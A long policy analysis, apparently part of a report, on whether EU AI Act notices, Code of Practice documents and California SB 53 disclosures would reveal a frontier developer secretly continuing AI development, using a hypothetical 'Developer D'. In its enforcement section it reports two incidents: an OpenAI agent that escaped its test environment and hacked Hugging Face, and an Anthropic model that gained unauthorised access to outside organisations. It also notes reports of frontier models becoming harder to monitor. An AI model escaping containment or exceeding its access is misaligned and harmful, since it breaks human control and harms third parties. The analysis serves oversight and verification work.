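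The margin matters most when someone compares two models. If D reported 6.0 × 10^26 for its last model and 2.0 × 10^27 for its next one, the reported increase would be 3.3-fold. If each estimate could be off by up to 30%, the true increase could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 6.2-fold. A company would probably use the same method both times and make similar errors, which would narrow the range considerably.

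### Postponed runs and extended models

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require a developer to report that it has postponed, shrunk or cancelled a run. A developer must notify the Commission again only if the Commission accepted its argument that its model poses no systemic risk and the facts behind that decision have changed substantially. Otherwise, the notice stays in the Commission's records unchanged, even if the developer never trains the model.

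The American proposal was useful because a company that dropped a training run from its plans would have had to send BIS an affirmation. The EU does not require the same company to report anything. The company can tell the AI Office voluntarily, and the guidelines encourage close informal cooperation during training, but the AI Office would then be relying on the company's word.

The Commission's definition of a model also affects what a notice can show. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. If D spent another 10^27 operations on reinforcement learning to improve its last model, Article 52 would not require another notice, because the Commission would already know that the model was above the threshold. A different company that modified the model using more than about a third of the original training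 compute would become responsible for it as a new provider, but the original developer can use far more than a third and still have the same model.

The Commission defines a model this broadly because the steps of developing one are hard to separate. The definition also keeps a developer responsible for a model throughout its life. But with it, a rise in notices shows only that a developer is starting more large pretraining runs, and a fall could mean that the developer has moved its computing to later stages of training.

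### The file on each released model

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main training choices, the data, the computing power used, the training time and the energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe in detail its evaluations, with results, and any adversarial testing.

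Annex XI does not specify how precise the figures must be, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. The Code, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out a Model Documentation Form that indicates which of three groups each item is meant for: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state, and companies that build products on the model. Developers that do not sign must still document what Annex XI lists, and the Commission warns that these developers may receive more requests for information.

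| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Two significant figures | Power of ten only | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
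| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, the highest being over a trillion | The same range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Date of release on the EU market | Exact date | Exact date | Exact date |

The figures for the AI Office and national authorities set the minimum precision, so a developer may report more precisely. The entry for companies building on the model is blank because *Annex XII* of the Act, which lists what those companies must receive, includes the architecture and number of parameters but not computing.

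With the full set of figures, the AI Office can check whether a developer's figures agree with each other. A chip-day is one chip running for one day. Suppose D's file on its last model gives 6.0 × 10^26 operations, 7 × 10^6 H100-days and 70 days of training. An H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day, so 7 million H100-days give about 6.0 × 10^26 operations, which matches the reported total. Dividing the chip-days by the days of training gives an average of about 100,000 chips.

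The number of parameters and the size of the data give another check. The guidelines offer an approximate formula for many large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model learns from. If D's file lists 2.0 × 10^12 parameters and 5.0 × 10^13 tokens, the formula again gives 6.0 × 10^26. The formula covers only the basic training pass and doesn't suit every model design, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of a false report. Both checks rely on figures from the same company, so they would catch a careless error or a lie about a single figure, but a developer that wanted to deceive could make all the numbers agree.

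A national authority sees much less, except on energy. It gets only the order of magnitude of training compute, but it gets energy use to two significant figures. Energy use rises roughly in line with operations if the chips are the same, so an authority could compare the energy figures for two runs to better estimate how much bigger one was than the other.

### Who can read the file, and when

The developer must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market, update it as the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. The developer does not submit the form automatically. The AI Office has to request it under Article 91 of the Act, which gives the Commission its power to request information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items strictly necessary for the AI Office's task at that time.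 A national authority has to go through the AI Office and must also need the items for its supervision.

The developer must give companies building on its model their part of the file without waiting for a request. If they ask for further information that they need, the developer normally has 14 days to answer. This does little to help a rival judge the developer's pace. Even a rival that became a customer would learn only a range for the number of parameters, and most people who follow the industry would already guess that a leading model belonged in the highest range.

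Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets in anything they receive, and to keep it secure. The Commission applies the same confidentiality to its investigations. No provision lets a developer have the AI Office confirm its figures to competitors, but the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation themselves.

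The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but the Act does not require the list to include the models' computing or when they were trained. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, which serves people such as copyright holders who want to know what went into a model. The Commission published a template for this summary on 24 July 2025 (Paul Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). The summary could show that a developer had changed its sources of data, but a developer could publish the same summary whether or not it had slowed.

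Compliance has been poor even with this modest duty. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had so far published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none at all. Such developers are unlikely to volunteer figures on their research compute.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes the same exclusion in Article 2(8), which sets the Act's scope. This exemption matters more for detecting a slowdown than any detail of the forms, because a developer that secretly continued its AI development would do so with experiments and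 unreleased models.

Developer D's hidden experiments each use just under 10^26 operations, so the American rule did not cover them, but that is almost ten times the EU threshold. If the Act covered them, D might owe the Commission about 75 notices over nine months, and would have to explain why it was sending them after stopping its large runs. But D does not plan to sell the experimental models, so it can argue that they fall under the exemption. The guidelines support this, since they describe the large pretraining run as something that may follow "smaller experimental training runs" and start a model's lifecycle only with the large run.

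The guidelines may offer a way around this. They treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If D's unreleased model writes much of the code behind D's products, the AI Office could argue that the products now depend on it. If that argument succeeded, D would have to document the model and, on request, hand over its training compute and test results, which would be the best evidence of pace the Act could produce. D would answer that it uses the model only for research. The guidelines do not discuss AI research as a form of internal use, so neither side has clear text to rely on.

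### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This power would help with an unreleased model if the exemption did not interfere.

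The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

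The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, the physical protection of models, the access developers gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention training compute or the pace of development.

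A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not answering. Mätzler also noted that the AI Office had opened a channel for whistleblowers. The channel comes closer to the kind of check Palisade Research had wanted from BIS, but the Act does not prohibit fast research, so an employee who knew that D had broken a promise to slow down would have nothing to report unless D had also broken a duty under the Act.

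The Commission's most serious case so far began with two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing the same report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) added that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This is encouraging for verification, since the AI Office did not just accept what the companies chose to give it.

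The Commission's questions became more specific in November. It asked for the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

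The case will test the research exemption. Some lawyers argue that both incidents happened during testing, which the Act doesn't cover. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The guidelines partly support this reading. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, and the developer must assess the model's risks throughout, including before release. They also count cyberattacks connected with a model's infrastructure among the serious incidents a developer must report.

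The lawyers' reading would let a developer avoid every duty during training, which is hard to reconcile with a notice that may be due before training ends. The Commission's reading is strongest for a model that the developer intends to sell and much weaker for one that the developer never intends to release, because the Act's definition excludes research models and such a model will never be placed on the market. D's experiments might therefore fall outside the Act even if the Commission won this case completely.

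In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, two other civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures on computing and test results. Verifying computing would help most if it covered research compute as well as the operations that went into released models, but the proposal as summarised does not specify whether it covers both.

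### Developer D under the AI Act

Suppose D sells its models in Europe and follows the Code of Practice. Its last model reached the EU market on 15 January. On 20 March, D finishes its estimate for the next run, 2.0 × 10^27 operations, so it must notify the Commission by 3 April, and it does. A few days after sending the notice, in the real slowing and concealed continuation situations, D postpones the run from 10 May to 10 February next year.

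The Commission holds the same notice in all three situations, and D is not required to correct it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who put the chance of real slowing at 20% would still put it at 20%. BIS's proposed affirmation would at least have ruled out ordinary pace, raising that figure to 50%.

If D had decided to postpone before making its estimate, it would have sent no notice until the following winter. An official who knew that D had planned a run for May could have taken the silence as a sign of a delay and would again have ended at 50%, but officials would rarely know about such a plan. A company that is between models sends the Commission nothing anyway, and Article 52 does not require a statement that no run is planned.

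The AI Office could ask D whether the run had started. It would have a legitimate reason to ask, because the Commission interprets the duties to assess and reduce risks as beginning with the large pretraining run. An honest answer would distinguish ordinary pace from the other two situations within weeks. To distinguish real slowing from concealment, the AI Office would have to ask about total research compute or the abilities of unreleased models, and explain why it needed the answer to enforce the Act. D's lawyers would probably object that those questions concerned research.

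The files come later. At ordinary pace, D trains from May to July, spends three months on later training and tests, and releases the model on 15 October. If D postpones, everything happens nine months later and the release falls on 15 July the following year. The two files would contain the entries below. The figures for parameters and data are invented to fit the formula above, and the energy figures cover only the chips, at about 700 watts each.

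| Entry | AI Office: last model | AI Office: next model | National authority: last model | National authority: next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 10^26 or 10^27, depending on rounding | 10^27 |
| Training time | 70 days, 7 × 10^6 H100-days | 70 days, 2 × 10^7 H100-days | One to three months | One to three months |
| Energy (megawatt-hours) | 1.2 × 10^5 | 3.9 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^5 | 3.9 × 10^5 |
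| Parameters | 2.0 × 10^12 | 4.0 × 10^12 | Over a trillion | Over a trillion |
| Training data (tokens) | 5.0 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 |

If D rounds training compute to the nearest power of ten, a national authority would see 10^27 for both models and no growth. The increase would look tenfold if D rounds down. The energy figures show the true increase of a little over three times. Companies building on D's models would see two release dates and the same parameter range for both models.

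The AI Office can combine the compute figures with the release dates. At the ordinary pace, compute grows 3.3-fold in nine months, or about 5-fold a year. After the postponement, it grows 3.3-fold in 18 months, or about 2.2-fold a year. These rates suggest a substantial slowdown, but their ranges overlap in the worst case under the 30% margin, where the ordinary rate could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 11-fold a year and the rate after the postponement from 1.5-fold to 3.4-fold. The gap between release dates is more reliable than the compute figures because D cannot misestimate it.

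The gap is also ambiguous, because the form asks for the length of training and a description of the period D measured but doesn't require a start date. D could have trained the model on schedule in May, used it privately for nine extra months, and delayed only the release, to the following July. The entries in the table would be identical to those of a company that had postponed training.

Real slowing and concealed continuation would also produce the same entries, because D's secret experiments contributed to the new model only through what its researchers learned. The one partial exception would be if D's unreleased model had written training data for the new one during the nine months. If that took 5 × 10^26 operations, D would have to add them to the total, raising it to 2.5 × 10^27. The AI Office might wonder why the total was higher than in the notice, but it could not be sure that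 D had continued in secret, since an honest estimate of 2.0 × 10^27 can be off by that much.

The evaluation results that Annex XI requires could help more, because D's new model should score higher on the same tests after nine months of hidden research than after nine months of real slowing. But the AI Office would have only one set of scores. To recognise concealment, it would need to know how well the model would have scored if D had slowed, and only D has the internal records to estimate that.

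The AI Office would also have to wait. D decides to postpone in early April but does not need to have a file on the new model until 15 July of the following year, more than 15 months later. The AI Office must then request the file, state its purpose, and wait for the answer. Rivals deciding in April whether to slow down too would learn nothing from the file during those 15 months, and Article 78 would prevent them from seeing it afterwards.

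## The EU Code of Practice's safety frameworks and model reports

The notice and the technical file mainly record how much computing went into a model. Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties that concern what models with systemic risk can do. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware that runs them from theft and attack. The Act states these duties in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which also contains the Model Documentation Form, turns them into procedures with deadlines. When the Code came out, CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

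The most interesting provision for judging pace commits developers to estimate when they will have a model that passes their next level of dangerous capability. Neither BIS's quarterly notices nor the EU notice routinely included a capability forecast.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which had said it would not sign (Kroet, 2025), is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

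A developer that has not signed the Code still owes all four duties under Article 55. It must show that it meets them by other adequate means, and the European Commission assesses whether its arguments for those means hold up. But none of the four duties mentions a forecast, so a non-signatory could probably comply without giving one. Meta has not signed, so a rival trying to tell whether it had slowed might not have a forecast, the most useful item in this chapter for that purpose. Even for a signatory, the Code provides that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

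### What reaches the AI Office

A signatory writes two main documents. The safety framework describes how the company as a whole judges and reduces systemic risks. The model report explains why the company considers one model's risks acceptable.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework | The developer must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access within five business days of that. |
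| Framework updates | Within five business days of the developer confirming the update |
| Model report | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first |
| Model report updates | Within five business days of the developer confirming the update, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
| Serious incident reports | Between two and 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, then every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

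The AI Office sees the framework unredacted. It also sees the model report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It must keep both documents confidential. The developer publishes summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information from them.

The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The report must identify the model, and the duty applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. If an unreleased model broke into another company's computers, the AI Office should therefore learn within days that the model existed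 and something about its abilities. That could contradict a claim to have slowed, but a developer that secretly continued without an incident would file nothing.

### What the documents contain about pace

The framework must divide each major risk into tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The chapter requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes AI that improves AI models on its own.

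For each of these risks, the developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. Because the estimate covers when the developer will have such a model, planning a later release does not by itself push the date back. After releasing a model, the developer must use its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates.

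The framework must also describe "trigger points" at which the developer runs quick tests on a model during its development. A trigger point might be a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. This is one of the few commitments in the Code that apply during training, and a series of scores on the same tests would be good evidence of the pace of development. But the developer keeps the scores with its other evaluation records, and the AI Office has to request them. The tests also start only with the large pretraining run, when a model's lifecycle begins.

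At least once a year after a release, the developer must assess whether its framework is still adequate, taking into account how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. That outlook would reveal a lot about a planned slowdown. But the chapter does not list the assessment among the documents the developer sends, so the AI Office would normally see only the resulting changes to the framework and a changelog explaining how and why the developer made them.

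The model report contains several further items that bear on pace:

- how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models;
- how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities;
- all results of evaluations that are relevant to the model's systemic risks, and how the scores compare across versions of the model;
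- developments that materially change the risks, such as a new architecture that makes much better use of computing, or a newly found relationship between computing and performance that suggests a way to improve models.

The item on using a model to develop other models covers the input to AI progress that a count of operations captures least. If a developer wrote that its model now produced most of its research code, the AI Office would know that progress could continue without a large training run. But the chapter does not require a number, so a developer could write "We use the model to write and review code" whether its research was running at its old speed or at twice that speed.

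Decisions to hold back are less visible than decisions to go ahead. A signatory can proceed with developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and the model report must explain how it decided to proceed. If a company stopped work on a model because the risks were too high, that would slow its development, but it would have no released model to report on. It would have to keep a record of the decision and show it to the AI Office on request.

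### The estimated date as evidence

A developer's estimate of when it will reach the next tier is some evidence of its pace, because a developer that expected its models to improve more slowly, and reported this honestly, would give a later date whatever the size of its next training run. The estimate could therefore reflect experiments, better methods and AI doing research, which the measures of training compute mostly leave out.

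A later date can have causes other than a slowdown, though. The developer might have found the tier harder to reach than it expected, changed the tests that define it, or redrawn the tiers so that the next one starts further away. A date may also move closer without any acceleration if a cautious developer treats a tier as reached because it cannot rule that out. The changelog should help the AI Office distinguish between these explanations, since the developer has to record its reasons, but the AI Office would be relying on the developer's own account.

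The format of a forecast also affects whether it would reveal a slowdown. Suppose a developer estimates in January that it will pass the next tier between October and the following September. If it then postpones its next model from October to the following July, both dates fall inside the range, and it has no clear need to revise the estimate. A probability distribution would be more sensitive, because the developer would have to move probability from the earlier months to the later ones. The chapter lets the developer choose the format. It also lets companies draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates they produce together. Pooling may well make a forecast more accurate, but it makes the forecast less informative about any one company, because a date taken from an industry survey would hardly move if one participant slowed.

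Companies also have a reason to prefer late dates. The framework must describe the safety and security measures that each tier would require, and a distant date makes expensive preparations look less urgent. A developer that wanted credit for slowing would have a second reason to give a late date. An earlier date is more believable because it brings the developer more scrutiny. If a company announced a slowdown and then moved its estimate to an earlier date, a reader should give the estimate more weight than the announcement.

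Nobody can check a forecast when the developer makes it, but the AI Office could check its assumptions. If the forecast assumes that research compute will fall by half, the office could ask for the compute records, subject to the limits on its requests. It could also compare the forecast date with evaluation scores in earlier model reports and with its own view of the field. According to Uuk, in November 2026 the office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, a review of technological developments that covered the automation of AI research.

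The AI Office could also check a developer's forecasts against what later happens. A developer may pass one or two tiers a year, so the office would need several years to learn whether the forecast dates tend to be too late. Even a large error would not prove dishonesty, because honest forecasters of AI progress are often wrong and the chapter describes signatories' statements about future developments as "subject to change". The office could learn faster if every company forecast its scores on the same tests every six months. It chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently, and the taskforce could agree on a format for these forecasts.

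### What developers have published

The public frameworks of two leading signatories would not help a rival learn when they expect to reach each risk tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is the public summary of its EU framework and also covers California's framework requirement. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model has about the same impact as a human expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks, and a Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. OpenAI does not estimate when it will reach any of these tiers. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it describes its approach as still exploratory.

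The summary may leave out dates that appear in the version for the AI Office, because the Code allows companies to remove sensitive commercial information and a company's forecast of its own progress is sensitive. The missing dates therefore do not show that OpenAI has broken its commitment, but without them Anthropic or Google could not use the document to see whether OpenAI had slowed.

OpenAI's summary is also a little looser than the chapter in ways that affect pace. The chapter excuses a developer from the six-month update of a model report if the model's capabilities have not changed, whereas OpenAI's summary excuses it if they have not *materially* changed. OpenAI's examples of trigger points for quick tests are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. The chapter's examples include elapsed time and training compute, which would produce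 a more regular series of scores. OpenAI applies its risk assessment mainly to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that involve evading oversight.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google tests how close a model is to a level and sets an alert threshold below it, to warn when a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Setting this threshold requires some view of how fast the models are improving. The framework allows for more frequent tests if fast progress makes the safety buffer too small. But the part on these assessments gives neither the rate of progress nor any dates.

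Google also treats its own progress at speeding up AI research as possible evidence of whether a model has reached the critical levels for that ability. Its model reports should then contain some of this evidence, because the chapter requires any information relevant to understanding the results of a risk analysis. That would be close to a direct measurement of pace, but Google would take the measurement itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

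Publishing dates is at least feasible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Meanwhile, rivals can learn something from the reports companies publish with new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model against the company's capability levels. A rival could compare such reports over the years to see when each model crossed a level, but only for models that Google released.

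### Developer D's reports

Developer D has signed the Code. It notified the Commission of its next training run on 3 April and postponed the run by nine months a few days later. It must have a confirmed framework by 1 May, four weeks after the notice. D already has one from its last model and could argue that this is enough. But the chapter also commits D to keeping the framework up to date, and D's estimates assumed the run would take place in May. Suppose D therefore revises those estimates and sends the AI Office the updated framework with a changelog in early May.

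The changelog would probably be the first document to show the AI Office that D had postponed the run. As with BIS's proposed affirmation, an official who learned this could rule out that D was moving at its ordinary pace, and would raise their estimate of the chance of real slowing from 20% to 50%.

The official could learn more from the estimates. If D has slowed, an honest estimate would move later by about nine months or more, because D has also halved its research. If D is continuing its research in secret, an honest estimate would move by less, because D expects to start the postponed run with better methods. D could conceal its research from BIS and the EU's notification system without lying. To conceal it here, D would have to give the AI Office a forecast it did not believe, or at least choose the latest date it could defend.

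A developer could easily push back a forecast date without having slowed. Suppose D would move its date back by nine months 80% of the time if it had slowed, and 40% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing that change raises the official's estimate that D has slowed from 50% to 67%.

The official can test the forecast when D releases the postponed model. Suppose D's revised framework puts the probability of passing the next cyberattack tier by the following July at 30%. If D has slowed, that figure is honest. If D has continued in secret, the true figure is 70%, and D has reported the one it would have given if it had slowed. D releases the model on 15 July and reports its test results. If the model has passed the tier, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, about 0.43, and the official's estimate of the probability that D has really slowed falls from 67% to 46%. If it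 has not, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, about 2.3, and the estimate rises to 82%. Unlike the technical file, the framework gives the official a dated prediction to compare with the new model. But the comparison comes more than 14 months after the revised forecast, and D could weaken the test by making the forecast vaguer.

In between, D might owe the AI Office a six-month update of the report on its last model, which it released on 15 January. The update would be due on 15 July and include D's plans for the next six months. If D used its unreleased model to improve the one on the market, it would have to describe this. D could avoid the update by leaving the released model as it was, because the duty lapses if the model's capabilities have not changed. That would hurt D commercially, since customers expect regular improvements. An unchanged model would also look the same whether D had really slowed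 or was secretly continuing development.

D would not have to describe its experiments or its unreleased model directly in any report. It writes model reports only for models it places on the market, and the item on using a model to develop other models covers the model being reported on. D could also claim the Act's research exemptions, although the AI Office might answer that building a commercial product is not purely scientific research.

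The report on the new model, due on 15 July of the second year, should reveal a little of the hidden work. D must describe how it developed the model, including any new architecture or training technique that materially changed the risks. Nine months of full-speed research should produce more of these than nine months at half speed. But D needs to give only a high-level description and does not have to date its discoveries, and the AI Office would not know which methods a slower D would have found. A rival would see even less, because D could remove the methods from the public summary as commercial secrets.

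## California's published reports and confidential summaries

The documents that developers send to the EU's AI Office are mostly confidential, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes developers publish their main safety documents, so a rival deciding whether to slow can read them as soon as they appear. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It matters well beyond the state because many developers have their headquarters there, including 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

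### Who the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained such a model or has started a training run intended to pass that threshold, so the duties can start before the model is finished.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning or other material modification. BIS's proposed rule left it unclear whether a company had to add these stages together, but California's law requires it. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model under California's law.

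The count still covers one model at a time. It doesn't include a company's total research compute, or experiments that each stay below 10^26 operations, however many the company runs. A developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold, or that it has started, postponed or cancelled a run. California has no equivalent of BIS's proposed affirmation or the EU's notice.

A frontier developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, which makes it a "large frontier developer."

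| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Always on the developer's website, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Staff of the state's emergency services office who need to know |
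| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The same office, which can pass it to other parts of government |

### The published framework

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, how it reviews a model before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The privacy committee of the California Assembly (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, so a developer must explain its approach but can choose almost any one.

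None of the ten subjects is a forecast. The EU's Code of Practice includes an estimate of when a developer will pass its next level of capability, which is the Code's most useful item for judging pace, but California has no equivalent. OpenAI uses one public document for both regimes, and that document gives no such dates.

The framework could still help a developer convince others that it had slowed, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and the state can sue if it does not. Suppose a developer wrote into its framework that, until its safeguards improved, it would start no training run above 10^26 operations and use no more than 5 × 10^27 operations a year on research. The state could enforce that promise, unlike one in a press release. The developer could withdraw it, but would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so rivals would learn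 of the change, though perhaps a month late.

Few companies are likely to volunteer a promise to slow, and nobody outside would be checking their chips. But the law does add consequences for breaking such a promise, which makes it better evidence than one with no consequences.

### What a transparency report must contain

When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. For every frontier developer, the report has to include:

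- the developer's website address;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework.

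Neither list includes training compute, and the only date required is the release date. The report doesn't have to state when training began or ended, how many parameters the model has, or how long the company's staff used it before its public release. A rival therefore learns much less from a California report than the AI Office can learn from an EU technical file. It gets a summary of risk results and the release date, which the developer would have announced anyway.

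Whether a company has any duties under California's law depends on the size of its training runs, but no outsider receives that figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The department only makes recommendations to the legislature, but it could recommend requiring developers to publish their training compute, which would help outsiders verify this.

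As with the reports that companies publish under the EU's Code, a rival could compare risk results across several releases, but the capability levels are coarse and a developer can redefine them. The developer also decides in its framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so the number of reports depends partly on that decision.

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing. But the law doesn't require developers to publish their compute, so leaving it out doesn't count as a redaction and needs no explanation.

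### System cards as legal documents

A developer may publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Companies were already publishing these cards voluntarily, but since January 2026 parts of them have been legally required disclosures. Readers cannot easily tell which parts are required. Under the statute, the usual contents fall into the following categories.

| Content of a system card | Status for a large developer |
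|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Required |
| Whether the model reached a dangerous level in the developer's own framework | Required, as a summary |
| Testing by outsiders | The extent of it is required; their full findings are voluntary |
| Scores on general tests of coding, mathematics or science | Voluntary, unless the developer's framework uses them to assess catastrophic risk |
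| How much the model speeds up the developer's own research | Voluntary, with the same exception |
| Training compute and training dates | Voluntary |

If Google treats the document that sets its capability levels as its California framework, the law required a summary of how Gemini 4 Argon compared with those levels. The result of Anthropic's poll of its research staff on how much Claude Mythos Preview sped up their work is better evidence of pace than anything in a required report, but Anthropic could have withheld the figure. Even if it used the poll in a risk assessment, the law required only a summary.

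A developer can drop most of the parts of a system card that bear most directly on pace from its next one. If a company published its researchers' speedup for three models and left it out for the fourth, a rival might suspect that the number had become embarrassing or commercially sensitive, but the speedup might equally have become too hard to measure. The omission would be legal, so the company would not have to explain it.

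### The summaries of internal use

A large developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable" schedule and tells the office in writing. The law does not require the office to approve that schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

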